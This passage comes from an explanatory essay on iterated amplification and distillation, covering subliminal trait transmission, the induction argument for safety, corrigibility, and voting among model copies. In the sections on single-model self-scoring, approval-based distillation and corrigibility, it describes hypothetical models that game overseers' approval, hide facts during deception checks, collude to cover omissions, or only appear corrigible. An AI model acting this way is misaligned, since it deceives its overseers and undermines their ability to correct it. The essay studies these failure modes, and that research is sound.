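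The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had started as the same model. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. For a squared-error measure, the argument is short. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a small step of size η towards imitating them changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying that change by the teacher's own gives

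```
Δ · (η JᵀJΔ)  =  η ‖JΔ‖²  ≥  0
```

The theorem shows that a single small training step never moves the student away from the teacher and, apart from an exceptional case, moves it at least partly in the same direction. This holds for any training text, even text unrelated to what the teacher learned. The theorem doesn't predict how strongly a trait will show up after thousands of steps.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) challenge how general the effect is. They repeated the number experiment on open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, using LoRA. This training method needs less computation than full training. It leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction of limited complexity, or "rank", to them. When the teacher preferred wolves, the share of the student's answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3%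 at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. With those instructions removed at test time, the rank-32 student named wolves only 12.9% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by training models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation covers those results. Transmission occurs in some kinds of training, but nobody has yet established how strong it would be in the full training of a large model.

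Iterated amplification meets the main condition for the effect, because X learns from a team made of copies of itself. If one version of X acquired a bad trait, inspecting its answers for that trait might not stop the next version from inheriting it. But H writes or chooses part of the text, which should weaken the signal, unless H' does the writing and comes from the same base model. Starting each new X from a different base model would probably prevent the effect. The theorem applies equally to good traits, which are meant to carry over. The experiments are therefore a stronger argument against relying on people to screen the training text than against distillation itself.

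### Repeating the cycle

The experiments by Cloud and colleagues involve a single teacher and a single student. A loop could make a small problem grow. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this by giving models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and superstitious optimism, and repeatedly training on the outputs. ("Idempotent" means that doing something again changes nothing further.) In the basic version, each cycle starts from the same initial model, and only the text carries over:

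```
M(seed) = train( M(initial), examples of the trait )
M(1)    = train( M(initial), outputs of M(seed) )
M(j)    = train( M(initial), outputs of M(j−1) )
```

Another model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

This rarely happened with plain imitation, occurring in 12 of 270 trials in the experiments with free-form documents. In chat training, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples, but with 26 it dropped almost to zero by the sixth cycle. They repeated the later cycles of the 24-example run ten times with new random numbers, and the growth never recurred. Models in which a trait grew also tended to become incoherent, and one "lucky" model ended up writing mostly emojis.

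Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They always labelled the latest model's answer as the preferred one and the initial model's as the rejected one. When each cycle started from the latest weights, traits such as superstitious optimism grew in most settings, and the models often stayed fairly coherent. When each cycle started from the initial model instead, the growth mostly went away.

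This is only partly reassuring about imitation. The traits often decayed, and a loop that weakens sycophancy might also weaken a good trait. The decay may have been a return towards the initial model, in which case good traits that model already had would be safer than ones added later. The models were also small by current standards, and the training sets were small. Most importantly, the loop had no amplification step. Nobody split up questions or combined the answers of several copies, so the results don't cover traits that appear only when copies work together.

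The preference result suggests a risk in distillation with a reward. If copies of X help to mark X's answers and share its preferences, they may reward those preferences round after round. H is supposed to resist this, but the experiment had nobody in that role. Restarting from the initial model each round would be a precaution with comparatively little downside, because the amplified system's answers can pass on the new abilities.

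### Reasoning models

Today's reasoning models are trained in a related cycle. Cloud and colleagues describe language models attempting many solutions to a task, after which developers train them on the successful ones. Long written reasoning takes the place of H's team, because it lets a model give better answers than it would give immediately. Training then makes such answers more likely. Developers also train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of larger ones, which is distillation in the ordinary sense.

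The main difference is that reasoning models usually learn from a reward for the final outcome, such as a program passing its tests, while iterated amplification relies only on H's judgment of which answers are good. In this respect, current practice is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to Christiano's proposal, and doesn't help with a transport plan that nobody can check in time.

Models trained on written solutions also learn to write out their reasoning, whereas Christiano's X learns only to give the answer. So current practice keeps some of the text that his algorithm discards, although that text may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. GPT-6 Astra's apparent ability to do half an hour's mathematics without writing anything suggests that models can stop needing written steps even when nobody tries to remove them.

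When developers can't check outcomes, they often use preference training, and earlier models may write or rank the candidate answers. This resembles distillation with a reward, except that the judge is usually one person or one model rather than a team working through subquestions. The success of these methods is good evidence that networks can learn to reproduce slow work faster, but much weaker evidence that a person coordinating copies of a model can produce work worth learning from when nobody can check the result.

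## The induction argument for safety

Distillation should pass on the good properties of the system it copies, and amplification should leave those properties intact. In March 2017, Christiano put these two hopes together into an argument by induction. Induction works like a row of dominoes: if the first one falls, and each falling domino knocks over the next, they all fall. Here the property that travels down the row is being benign:

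1. The human, H, is benign.
2. If an overseer is benign, distillation produces a fast model that is also benign.
3. If a model is benign, H and many copies of it form a benign system.
4. Therefore every model in the series is benign.

H trains the first model, which is benign by premises 1 and 2. H and copies of this model form a benign system by premise 3, and that system trains the second model. Repeating these two steps shows that every later model is also benign, regardless of its capabilities.

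The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Christiano attached conditions to premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 assumes a working way to turn H's judgments into a training signal. It also assumes robustness, which here means that the model stays benign on unfamiliar inputs even if it handles them incompetently. Premise 3 assumes a working method of amplification, and Christiano counts a method as working only if the system acquires no new preferences as it becomes more capable. That makes premise 3 true almost by definition, but whether any real procedure fits the definition is an open question.

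The guarantee would therefore be conditional. If the premises held, people would have a reason, based on how they made a model, to trust it even if they couldn't understand or fully test it. This isn't a mathematical proof, because nobody has defined "benign" precisely enough to prove anything about it. Christiano wrote that he hadn't formalised his claims and didn't know whether anyone could do so completely. The guarantee also doesn't bound the probability of failure, which can grow with every round if each step is only very likely to succeed.

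Even premise 1 needs some care. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, pointed out that people aren't always aligned with their own interests, since others can get them to act against those interests. Today's developers would also start from a language model, so that model has to be benign too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers it an advantage of iterated amplification that models learn their abilities under supervision, without first absorbing harmful personas from human writing. Developers who start from a ready-made language model lose this advantage.

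### Matching the unsafe alternative

A benign model that was much weaker than its rivals would do little for safety, because people would use the rivals. Christiano therefore also claimed that the series eventually produces a model as capable as the best one the same learning algorithm could produce without safety measures. He limited both claims to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns directly which actions score well. He expected systems that plan extensively with a model of the world to need separate work.

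The second claim has three conditions:

- Amplification can pass every level of capability below the maximum. For each level, some model below it has an amplified version above it.
- Amplification is monotonic, so starting with a better model never gives a worse amplified system.
- Distillation produces a model at least as capable as the overseer or the learning algorithm, whichever is weaker.

Suppose the learning algorithm can reach a capability score of 200, and the series approaches 120 but never passes it. By the first condition, some level below 120, say 117, amplifies to a level above 120, say 123. Since the series gets ever closer to 120, it must reach 117. By monotonicity, the amplified system then scores at least 123. The learning algorithm can reach 123, so distillation gives a model that also scores at least 123, which contradicts the assumption that the series never passes 120.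 The same reasoning rules out every other ceiling below 200.

The series that gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 stalls at 120, because no model below 120 amplifies to anything above it. Yudkowsky gives a more concrete case in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, in which a network plays better Go the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Developers could train a second network to produce the result of a long run immediately, then run that network for longer. They would never get past the point where the original stops improving, because nothing outside the network measures whether its moves are getting better.

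Real abilities also don't lie on one scale, since one model may write better proofs while another writes better transit plans. Christiano allowed for pairs of models that can't be ranked, but he conceded that the whole argument rests on a "leaky abstraction" of capability.

He also estimated the price. The extra cost of training, as a share of the ordinary cost, is roughly

```
overhead  =  slowdown from safe training
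             + (overseer calls per model call) × (cost of one overseer call)

          =  10%  +  0.01% × 1000  =  20%
```

In this example, safety measures slow training by 10%, the overseer judges one model call in 10,000, and each judgment takes as many resources as a thousand model calls. The total overhead is 20%, which Christiano would have been happy with. But the total depends heavily on how often the overseer has to step in. If it judges one call in a hundred, the overhead is 1,010%, and training takes about eleven times the usual resources.

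Training a series of N models could also multiply the training time by N. The increase is much smaller if the early models train quickly. If each takes 20% as long to train as the next, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the training time of the last model alone. Christiano wanted this overhead to shrink towards zero as learning algorithms improve. He thought this was far from certain but plausible, partly because the concept of deferring to people may not get much harder to learn as tasks get more complex.

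The evidence since then is limited and not very encouraging. Iterated amplification roughly doubled the amount of computation on the 2018 puzzles, where a program that needed little computation took H's place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* reports no known state-of-the-art system trained by iterated amplification and attributes this to the cost of having a person split up every task. Training a network to do H's splitting, as in the 2018 algorithm, would reduce this cost. It wouldn't solve the other problem the paper raises, that splitting may eventually become too complex for human intelligence, in which case the first condition would fail.

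### One model that helps to score itself

Christiano doubted that anyone would train a long series of separate models. He thought it would be more practical to train a single model continuously, with H consulting the current version when scoring the model's answers. This avoids the N-fold increase in training, but it introduces a new way for the process to fail.

Suppose X writes comparisons of transport plans that leave out night-shift workers. H asks several copies of X whether a comparison leaves anyone out, and they answer that it doesn't, so the comparison gets a high score. The copies' replies also score well, because H checks them with more copies of X. If X admitted the omission, the other copies would contradict it and the honest reply would get a lower score. Training therefore doesn't correct X, because X's manipulation of the reward makes the reward favour manipulation.

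H can avoid this circularity by sometimes judging without X's help, or by consulting an older version of X, a technique that developers of game-playing programs use to keep training stable. Christiano noted that both remedies bring the series back in another form, though perhaps more efficiently. The 2018 program used a remedy of this kind, a running average of recent models. With a single model it's also harder to ensure that each overseer faces a model only slightly more capable than the last.

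The collapsed version doesn't fit the induction well, because premise 3 begins with a model that is already benign. When there's only one model, H's helpers are copies of the same model that has not yet been shown to be benign.

### Good workers in a bad system

Yudkowsky's main objection is to premise 3. He illustrates it with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room's replies are in fluent Chinese, but the person has no say in their content. Searle used the story to argue that running a program doesn't amount to understanding. Yudkowsky instead holds that the room as a whole can understand Chinese although the person in it doesn't. The person's lack of understanding doesn't carry over to the room, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect alignment to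 carry over any better.

Yudkowsky applies this to a system that Christiano had described to him, in which people work for a single day, pass around the phone numbers of other workers and have no picture of the whole. He calls it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The workers may all be good people, and the rules may even let them write a different symbol when they object, but neither helps if they can't tell which symbols lead to harm.

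Christiano answered that he had never relied on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, so he wants to build weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. For example, a thousand honest clerks adding up cost estimates for a city create no pressure towards deceiving it. But if they generate plans at random and keep whichever one most impresses the mayor, they do create that pressure, even though none of them wants to deceive anyone.

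This gives the narrower premise that if a model is benign, and H combines its copies without setting up a search for anything H would object to, then the combined system is benign. This premise is more believable than the original, but it depends on H recognising a harmful search. Yudkowsky worried that a large enough group of workers might in effect run such a search themselves, through an evolutionary algorithm that maximises their own approval. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation, and that this would put the proposal "back to square one".

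A later critic accused Christiano of claiming to have already removed the pressure to be misaligned, when even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employers'. Christiano replied that removing it was the goal. So the narrower premise states what designers have to achieve but is not evidence that they can.

A 2025 online exchange about handing alignment research over to AI systems shows why it is hard to replace one long period of work with many shorter ones. A proponent suggested that many simulated copies of Yudkowsky, each working for three months, might together produce what one copy would produce in six months. A critic answered that parallel workers can't speed up some computations much unless the number of workers grows exponentially. If the copies work one after another, each has to fit three months of understanding into a note for the next. Giving each worker a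 trivial task, such as acting as one logic gate in a computer, avoids both limits, but the Chinese Room objection then applies in full.

Premise 3 therefore requires steps that are small enough to combine but large enough for each worker to understand their step's purpose. Comparing two transport plans breaks down into steps of that size, but inventing Hessian-free optimisation may not. The critic also said that Ought's experiments with human workers hadn't worked at all, but the experiments don't support so strong a conclusion.

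The proponent didn't expect to rely mainly on amplification. In the scenario the proponent considered more realistic, developers train an AI mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then fine-tune it on harder ones. They examine how it changes its mind when it gets new evidence. If it does this as sensibly as the most reasonable people, and isn't faking, they can leave it to work on alignment for a long time and to prepare its successors. Yudkowsky had asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to produce good ones. The proponent's answer keeps the induction argument but now depends mainly on premise 2, because the AI's good habits must carry over from work that people can check to work that they can't.

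### Imitation and approval

The amount of unwanted optimisation introduced also depends on the kind of distillation. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared a version that imitates the amplified system with one that maximises its approval. He distinguished outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that actually pursued the training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces such a model.

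To assess outer alignment, Hubinger looked at what each version would converge to with unlimited data, computation and model size. The imitative version converges to HCH, a tree made up only of people. Developers can choose these people and tell them how to work, and can therefore hope that people do all the optimisation.

The approval version converges to a different tree:

```
Imitation:   H consults H, who consults H, who consults H ...

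Approval:    H consults M, which maximises the approval of
             H consulting M′, which maximises the approval of
             H consulting M″ ...
```

Here M is the newest model, M′ the one before it, and so on. Models sit between the people at every level, and each maximises the approval of a different group. Hubinger considered it "quite difficult" to give any guarantee about such a tree, since the models may learn to game the approval they receive. However, the approval version also converges to HCH if H scores an answer only by how close it is to what H would have said before reading it.

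This is a problem for the 2017 argument, because Christiano's premise 2 used a learned reward, and Hubinger finds that version harder to guarantee. The approval version may become more capable than HCH, since judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. It may also learn to produce ideas that sound convincing but are useless. If it takes years to find out that they are useless, as it would with a transit system, the approval version will look better than it is.

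Inner alignment is uncertain for both imitative and approval-based amplification. In Hubinger's imitative proposal, H and an earlier version of the model regularly inspect the new one for deception. This overseer is at least as strong as anything the new model has learned to imitate, but the model may become stronger than the overseer by finding a more efficient way to do the same work. In approval-based amplification, the model also has an incentive to hide facts from H during the inspection.

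Even imitation can introduce selection pressure if H works in a natural but careless way. In an example from *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, H gives several copies of a model different starting points, asks each for a plan, and stops at the first plan that looks acceptable. The next model learns to produce whatever H accepts fastest. Armstrong expected that after a few rounds the models would be very good at manipulating H, and that H would have only corrupted tools for detecting the manipulation.

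Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1% of plans contain a persuasive trick that makes H three times as likely to accept them, and each new model reproduces the mixture of accepted plans. The odds of a trick triple each time:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with the trick | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% |

Nobody in this story intends to deceive anyone. The story also fits the difference Roe and colleagues found between plain imitation and preference training. H could avoid this trap by reading all the plans instead of taking the first appealing one, though H would still favour persuasive plans to some extent. Searching for corrupted models has a similar drawback, because it selects for models that look honest, and it may be easier for a corrupted model than for an honest one to look "more saintly than the saints".

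### What exactly has to survive

Armstrong also questioned whether "preserving alignment" is a meaningful idea at all. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends messages. A box-moving agent may be aligned only as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead. In each case, alignment depends on the tasks a system has and the options open to it. Let T[n] be the tasks that the model A[n] works on, and P[n] the policies it can choose from. Then a check that A[n+1] is still aligned can mean two things:

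```
Easier to check:   A[n+1] is aligned on T[n]    using P[n]
What users need:   A[n+1] is aligned on T[n+1]  using P[n+1]
```

A model could pass the first check because it behaves well on the old tasks with the old options, and still do harm once it has new options. So ordinary good behaviour at one step of the induction doesn't guarantee good behaviour at the next.

In a later discussion with Armstrong, Christiano confirmed that he meant a more demanding property, under which an aligned model takes no unaligned actions and also judges its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the model after it. This property carries over from each model to the next by construction, but it's much harder to recognise in a person or a weak model. Armstrong suspected that any property suitable for the induction would either be too narrow to be useful or already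 contain a complete account of human values, in which case the induction would add nothing. He also allowed that the argument might work but that people might need only one or two rounds of it, for example to get help with the remaining problems of alignment.

His point about context also raises a problem inside the tree. Suppose an AI is driving someone to an important meeting and a pigeon is in the road. Whether the AI should avoid running it over depends partly on whether the bird is a common one or the last male of its species. A worker who receives only a subquestion can't know such things. Separating contexts to keep out the user's opinions therefore also removes information the worker needs to judge whether the subtask is harmless. H could send every worker the full context, but then the contexts would no longer be separate.

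### Corrigibility instead of agreement

In June 2017, less than three months after setting out the induction, Christiano wrote in *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) that he should have argued for preserving corrigibility instead of benignity. An AI is corrigible in his sense if it helps its overseers find and correct mistakes in it, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. Other writers often use the word more narrowly, for an AI that lets people switch it off.

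The change matters because it affects how errors pass from one model to the next. An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences. If X cares slightly too much about travel times, it will prefer a successor that does too, and the error will persist or get worse. A corrigible X prefers a successor that shares H's preferences. Even if X is wrong about how much travel time matters to H, it knows that H would want the mistake corrected, so it will point out its uncertainty.

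Christiano calls this a basin of attraction, a region from which everything flows towards the same place. He pictures the series of models as walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble doesn't matter, while people who think a model must match human values exactly picture it as walking along a balance beam. Amplified systems may drift away from H's values, but as long as they remain corrigible they will try to correct the drift. Only an error large enough to push a model out of the basin counts as a failure, so the induction no longer has to keep track of countless slight distortions.

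X has to defer to H because H wants it to, not as a means to its own goals. An agent that cooperates only because it believes H shares its long-term values will become an adversary as soon as their values diverge slightly.

Christiano expects corrigibility to be easy to learn, because a model doesn't need a detailed theory of human values to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be lied to. He also thinks that telling whether an action would mislead someone is easier than inventing a clever deception, and that smarter models will be better at telling. Yudkowsky considers this judgment of what is easy too human-centred. He also warns that a model may seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle.

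A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post explained the appeal of corrigibility in much the same way as Christiano, but added that it "may well be a mirage", since corrigibility could be as hard to learn, and as sensitive to error, as values. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) raises the possibility that values also have a broad basin, which would weaken the case for preferring corrigibility. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) doubts that iterated amplification will work very well, but treats the hope for AIs that do only what their supervisors would approve of as a separate idea. Corrigibility may therefore be worth pursuing even if the induction fails.

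Corrigibility seems easier to preserve through distillation than full agreement in values, because an imperfect copy can still be good enough. It helps less with amplification, because keeping H informed requires somebody in the system to know what the system is doing, and in a Chinese Room Bureaucracy nobody does. Every worker could answer H's questions honestly while the system as a whole pursued something that none of them understood. The ravine picture also depends on each model being a small step from the last. Restarting from the initial model in every round seemed a sensible precaution against traits that grow, but it makes each successor a newly trained network that may not be close to the last.

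Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that developers can't rely on the corrigibility basin even if an AI wants to help people fix its flaws. He compares the task to designing a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. Leaks are easy to find and repair there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once it passes every test on the lake, the builder can learn nothing more about storms from further testing there, and so needs a theory of waves, salt and metal fatigue.

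The real test of an AI's deference comes after it has helped with many large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. It may then find that it endorses something other than deference, much as a person may drop a habit that pleased their parents after examining it. A corrigible AI would gladly warn its developers, but it can't report a change of mind it hasn't had yet. When developers find bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train against it, but they can't tell whether this removes the cause or teaches the model to pass the test.

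Gillen accepts that each problem caught this way improves the odds a little. He still considers the approach "near guaranteed to fail", because the gains run out once the visible problems are gone. He bases that estimate on imagining how hypothetical designs could go wrong, which he admits could exaggerate the danger. Christiano's confidence that small faults in corrigibility will be corrected has no firmer basis, as he called his own account "not at all formal". An experiment could test part of the disagreement by making a model slightly less corrigible, letting it help train several successors, and measuring whether the fault shrinks or grows. However, the test conditions would still be milder than those the system would face in real use.

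## How errors grow and how voting reduces them

The induction works only if every step preserves safety, but a real step would only be very likely to preserve it. Suppose H consults ten copies of a model, each copy fails 1% of the time, and one failed copy is enough to spoil the result. All ten work with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the combined system fails 9.6% of the time. If distillation copies that system exactly, the next model also fails 9.6% of the time. When H consults ten copies of that model in the second round, the combined system fails 63% of the time, and in the third round it fails more than 99.9% of the time. A more reliable first model only delays this. If it fails once in a million calls, the failure rate still reaches 63% in the sixth round.

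Assuming that one failure spoils everything is pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, since H would probably notice a tram line priced at £9. The assumption is more reasonable for a copy trying to mislead H, because it would choose an answer that H can't recognise as wrong.

### A vote among three copies

In October 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy that he called reliability amplification, in which several copies of a model check one another to lower the chance of random failure. To state the goal, he treated a model as a random draw from a distribution of policies, where a policy is a complete rule for responding to any input. A distribution A is "ε-close" to benign if there is a distribution B, made up only of benign policies, such that

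```
TV(A, B)  =  ½ Σ |A(π) − B(π)|  ≤  ε        (summed over all policies π)
```

TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B assign to the same event. In Christiano's simpler picture, the system follows a well-meaning policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. Bounding this distance limits how often the adversarial policy acts, but not how much damage it does.

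A benign policy has to be benign on every input, so failures in this setup come from drawing a copy that isn't benign. Failures tied to particular inputs need a different remedy. The randomness is realistic enough, because a language model usually picks each word at random from the probabilities it computes. Christiano expected such randomness to leave a model with some chance of behaving badly on any given input.

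In his scheme, three independently drawn copies discuss the task for a while, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If all three copies mean well, the result is fine. If two or three are adversaries, the group fails, but this is rare:

```
3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³  =  3ε² − 2ε³  ≈  0.03%   when ε = 1%
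```

A single adversary is much more common, occurring almost 3% of the time. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the adversary's a third of the time, so the group would fail about as often as a single copy. The group can improve on this only if the two good copies recognise each other, or recognise good proposals, better than chance.

| Chance that a lone adversary wins | Group's failure rate when ε = 1% |
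|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (random choice) | about 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.32% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.06% |
| Never | 0.03% |

### When the errors shrink

Take the best case, in which a lone adversary never wins. If H puts each of ten subquestions to a group of three, the combined system fails about 0.3% of the time, less often than the single copy it started from. Repeating the cycle, with distillation adding no errors of its own, gives very different results depending on the starting point:

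| Round | No voting, starting at 1% | Voting, starting at 1% | Voting, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 13% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 0.0002% | 39% |

With N calls per round, the failure rate goes from ε to roughly 3Nε², so it shrinks only if ε is below roughly 1/(3N). This threshold is about 3.3% for ten calls and about 0.33% for a hundred. In practice the failure rate would also stop falling at some point, because H makes mistakes and training introduces errors.

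Distillation with a reward gives some protection against the overseer's occasional errors. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the overseer misjudges an action 1% of the time, the action's average reward changes by at most 0.01. A well-trained model should still avoid actions that the overseer nearly always marks as terrible. With imitation, the model learns to reproduce the overseer's errors along with the rest of its behavior.

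All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that a share c of failures is common to all copies, so that when one copy fails in this way, the others do too. Then

```
failure rate after the vote  ≈  cε + 3((1 − c)ε)²
```

Voting doesn't reduce the first term, which covers the failures that copies share. Making N calls multiplies that term by N, so the overall error rate falls below that of a single unvoted call only if c, the fraction of failures shared, is below roughly 1/N, or 10% for ten calls. Suppose each copy fails 1% of the time. If copies share 20% of their failures, voting lowers the failure rate to 0.22% per call, but the chance of a failure over ten voted calls is 2.2%. If they share 5%, that chance is only 0.77%. Using a more reliable model or more voters doesn't raise the 1/N limit on c.

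### Why plans are harder than sums

Engineers who need a very reliable computer can run each calculation three times and take the majority result. This works because a calculation has one right answer, so any two runs without faults will agree. But if a city asks three copies of an AI system for a transport plan, one may propose a tram, another bus lanes and the third a cycle network, which leaves no majority. Christiano gives an extreme case in which each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the chance of choosing it stays at 1%.

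A plan also takes many steps. Suppose the group votes for the first step of the tram plan, a survey for a tunnel. Only the copy that proposed the survey has a plan for using it. If that copy fails a month later, the other two can't take over, so the group has in effect been relying on one copy. Christiano's scheme therefore needs the copies to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. Two copies sharing the plan would be enough, as long as the third could settle later disputes between them.

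The scheme also needs copies of roughly equal ability, but the faulty copy may be cleverer than the others. Christiano accepted that two well-meaning people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably fail. Even if the adversary can't get its own proposal chosen, it can swing the vote towards whichever of the other two is more likely to fail in a way the well-meaning copies can't foresee. A group of three contains at least one adversary about 3ε of the time, so voting could be worse than trusting a single copy.

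Finally, time spent arguing is time not spent on the task, so a group that votes is less capable than one that doesn't. Suppose amplification adds Δ′ points of capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while voting divides the failure rate by R and costs Δ points. Christiano's condition for getting ahead on both is

```
Δ′ / log R′   >   Δ / log R
```

The logarithms are there because changes in the failure rate multiply while capability points add. For example, suppose amplification adds 10 capability points and makes failure ten times as likely, and each application of the voting scheme cuts the failure rate to a third but lowers capability by 4 points. It takes about 2.1 applications to cancel the increase in failure rate from one amplification, which lowers capability by 8.4 points and leaves a gain of 1.6. If each application lowered capability by 5 points, the total loss would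 be 10.5 points, and capability would fall over the series.

If good copies nearly always recognise each other, voting turns a failure rate of ε into about 3ε², and the condition is easy to meet once ε is small enough. This is because the rounds of amplification needed to win back the lost capability multiply the failure rate by a fixed amount, while voting divides it by a factor that grows as ε falls. If recognition is imperfect, voting only divides the failure rate by a constant, and the trade-off between reliability and capability matters. Christiano found the condition plausible but not certain. He thought cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if reliability amplification didn't work well.

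### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a language model to make every move correctly.

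Each move was a separate subtask for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length before it answers. The prompt contained the rules, a standard strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. In trials on sample moves, the model got 0.22% wrong, so without voting the first error in a run would come after about 450 moves on average.

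For each move, the program kept asking for answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, then

```
P(vote is right)  =  1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

With the error rate from the trials, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
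|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 450 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only a few more votes per move. Before the run, they projected a cost of about $3,500, compared with $9,400 for o3-mini, a reasoning model that made slightly fewer errors. GPT-4.1 nano costs less per word, but its projected cost was $41,900 because it got 36% of moves wrong and would have needed a lead of 29 votes.

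The program also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. When the researchers counted these long answers and repaired the badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would explain. Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate, but it removed some of the shared errors that can make a vote fail.

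One move, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two of these answers gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions. The program required an exact match, so it counted them as separate answers, which helped the correct one win. The correct answer's lead kept growing in further samples taken after the decision, so the result wasn't just lucky. The researchers found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

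The result confirms the arithmetic of voting under very favourable conditions. Each move had one right answer, and the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose laboratory led the work, describes the achievement as flawless execution of a known plan. In iterated amplification, H has to find the plan, and two good plans rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues consider it an open question whether there are important problems that can't be split finely enough. They also tested whether the model could propose the splits and vote on them when multiplying large numbers. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is promising, but multiplication also has one right answer.

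### Copies that make the same mistake

The errors in the Hanoi run were close enough to independent for voting to work, but errors on harder questions often aren't. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from several models, collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four answer options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the majority answer was wrong.

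GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases. These figures imply that when the majority was wrong, at least 80% of the answers agreed with it about 70% of the time. This isn't exactly the share c in the formula above, but it is far above 10%. The questions were very hard for this 2025 model, and an easier set would produce fewer high-agreement errors. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning before answering, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

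Using different models instead of copies helps only to a limited extent, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Models from the same company were more alike in their errors. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Since iterated amplification and distillation is meant to produce increasingly better models, voting among different models may become less useful as the method progresses.

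Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent votes. If each pair of n voters has correlation γ, then

```
effective votes  =  n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)
```

As n grows, this approaches 1/γ from below. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to about ten independent voters. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models with a correlation of about 0.52 were equivalent to 1.6 independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates about 2.2 for a panel of nine models and argues that no way of weighting their votes would raise this to three.

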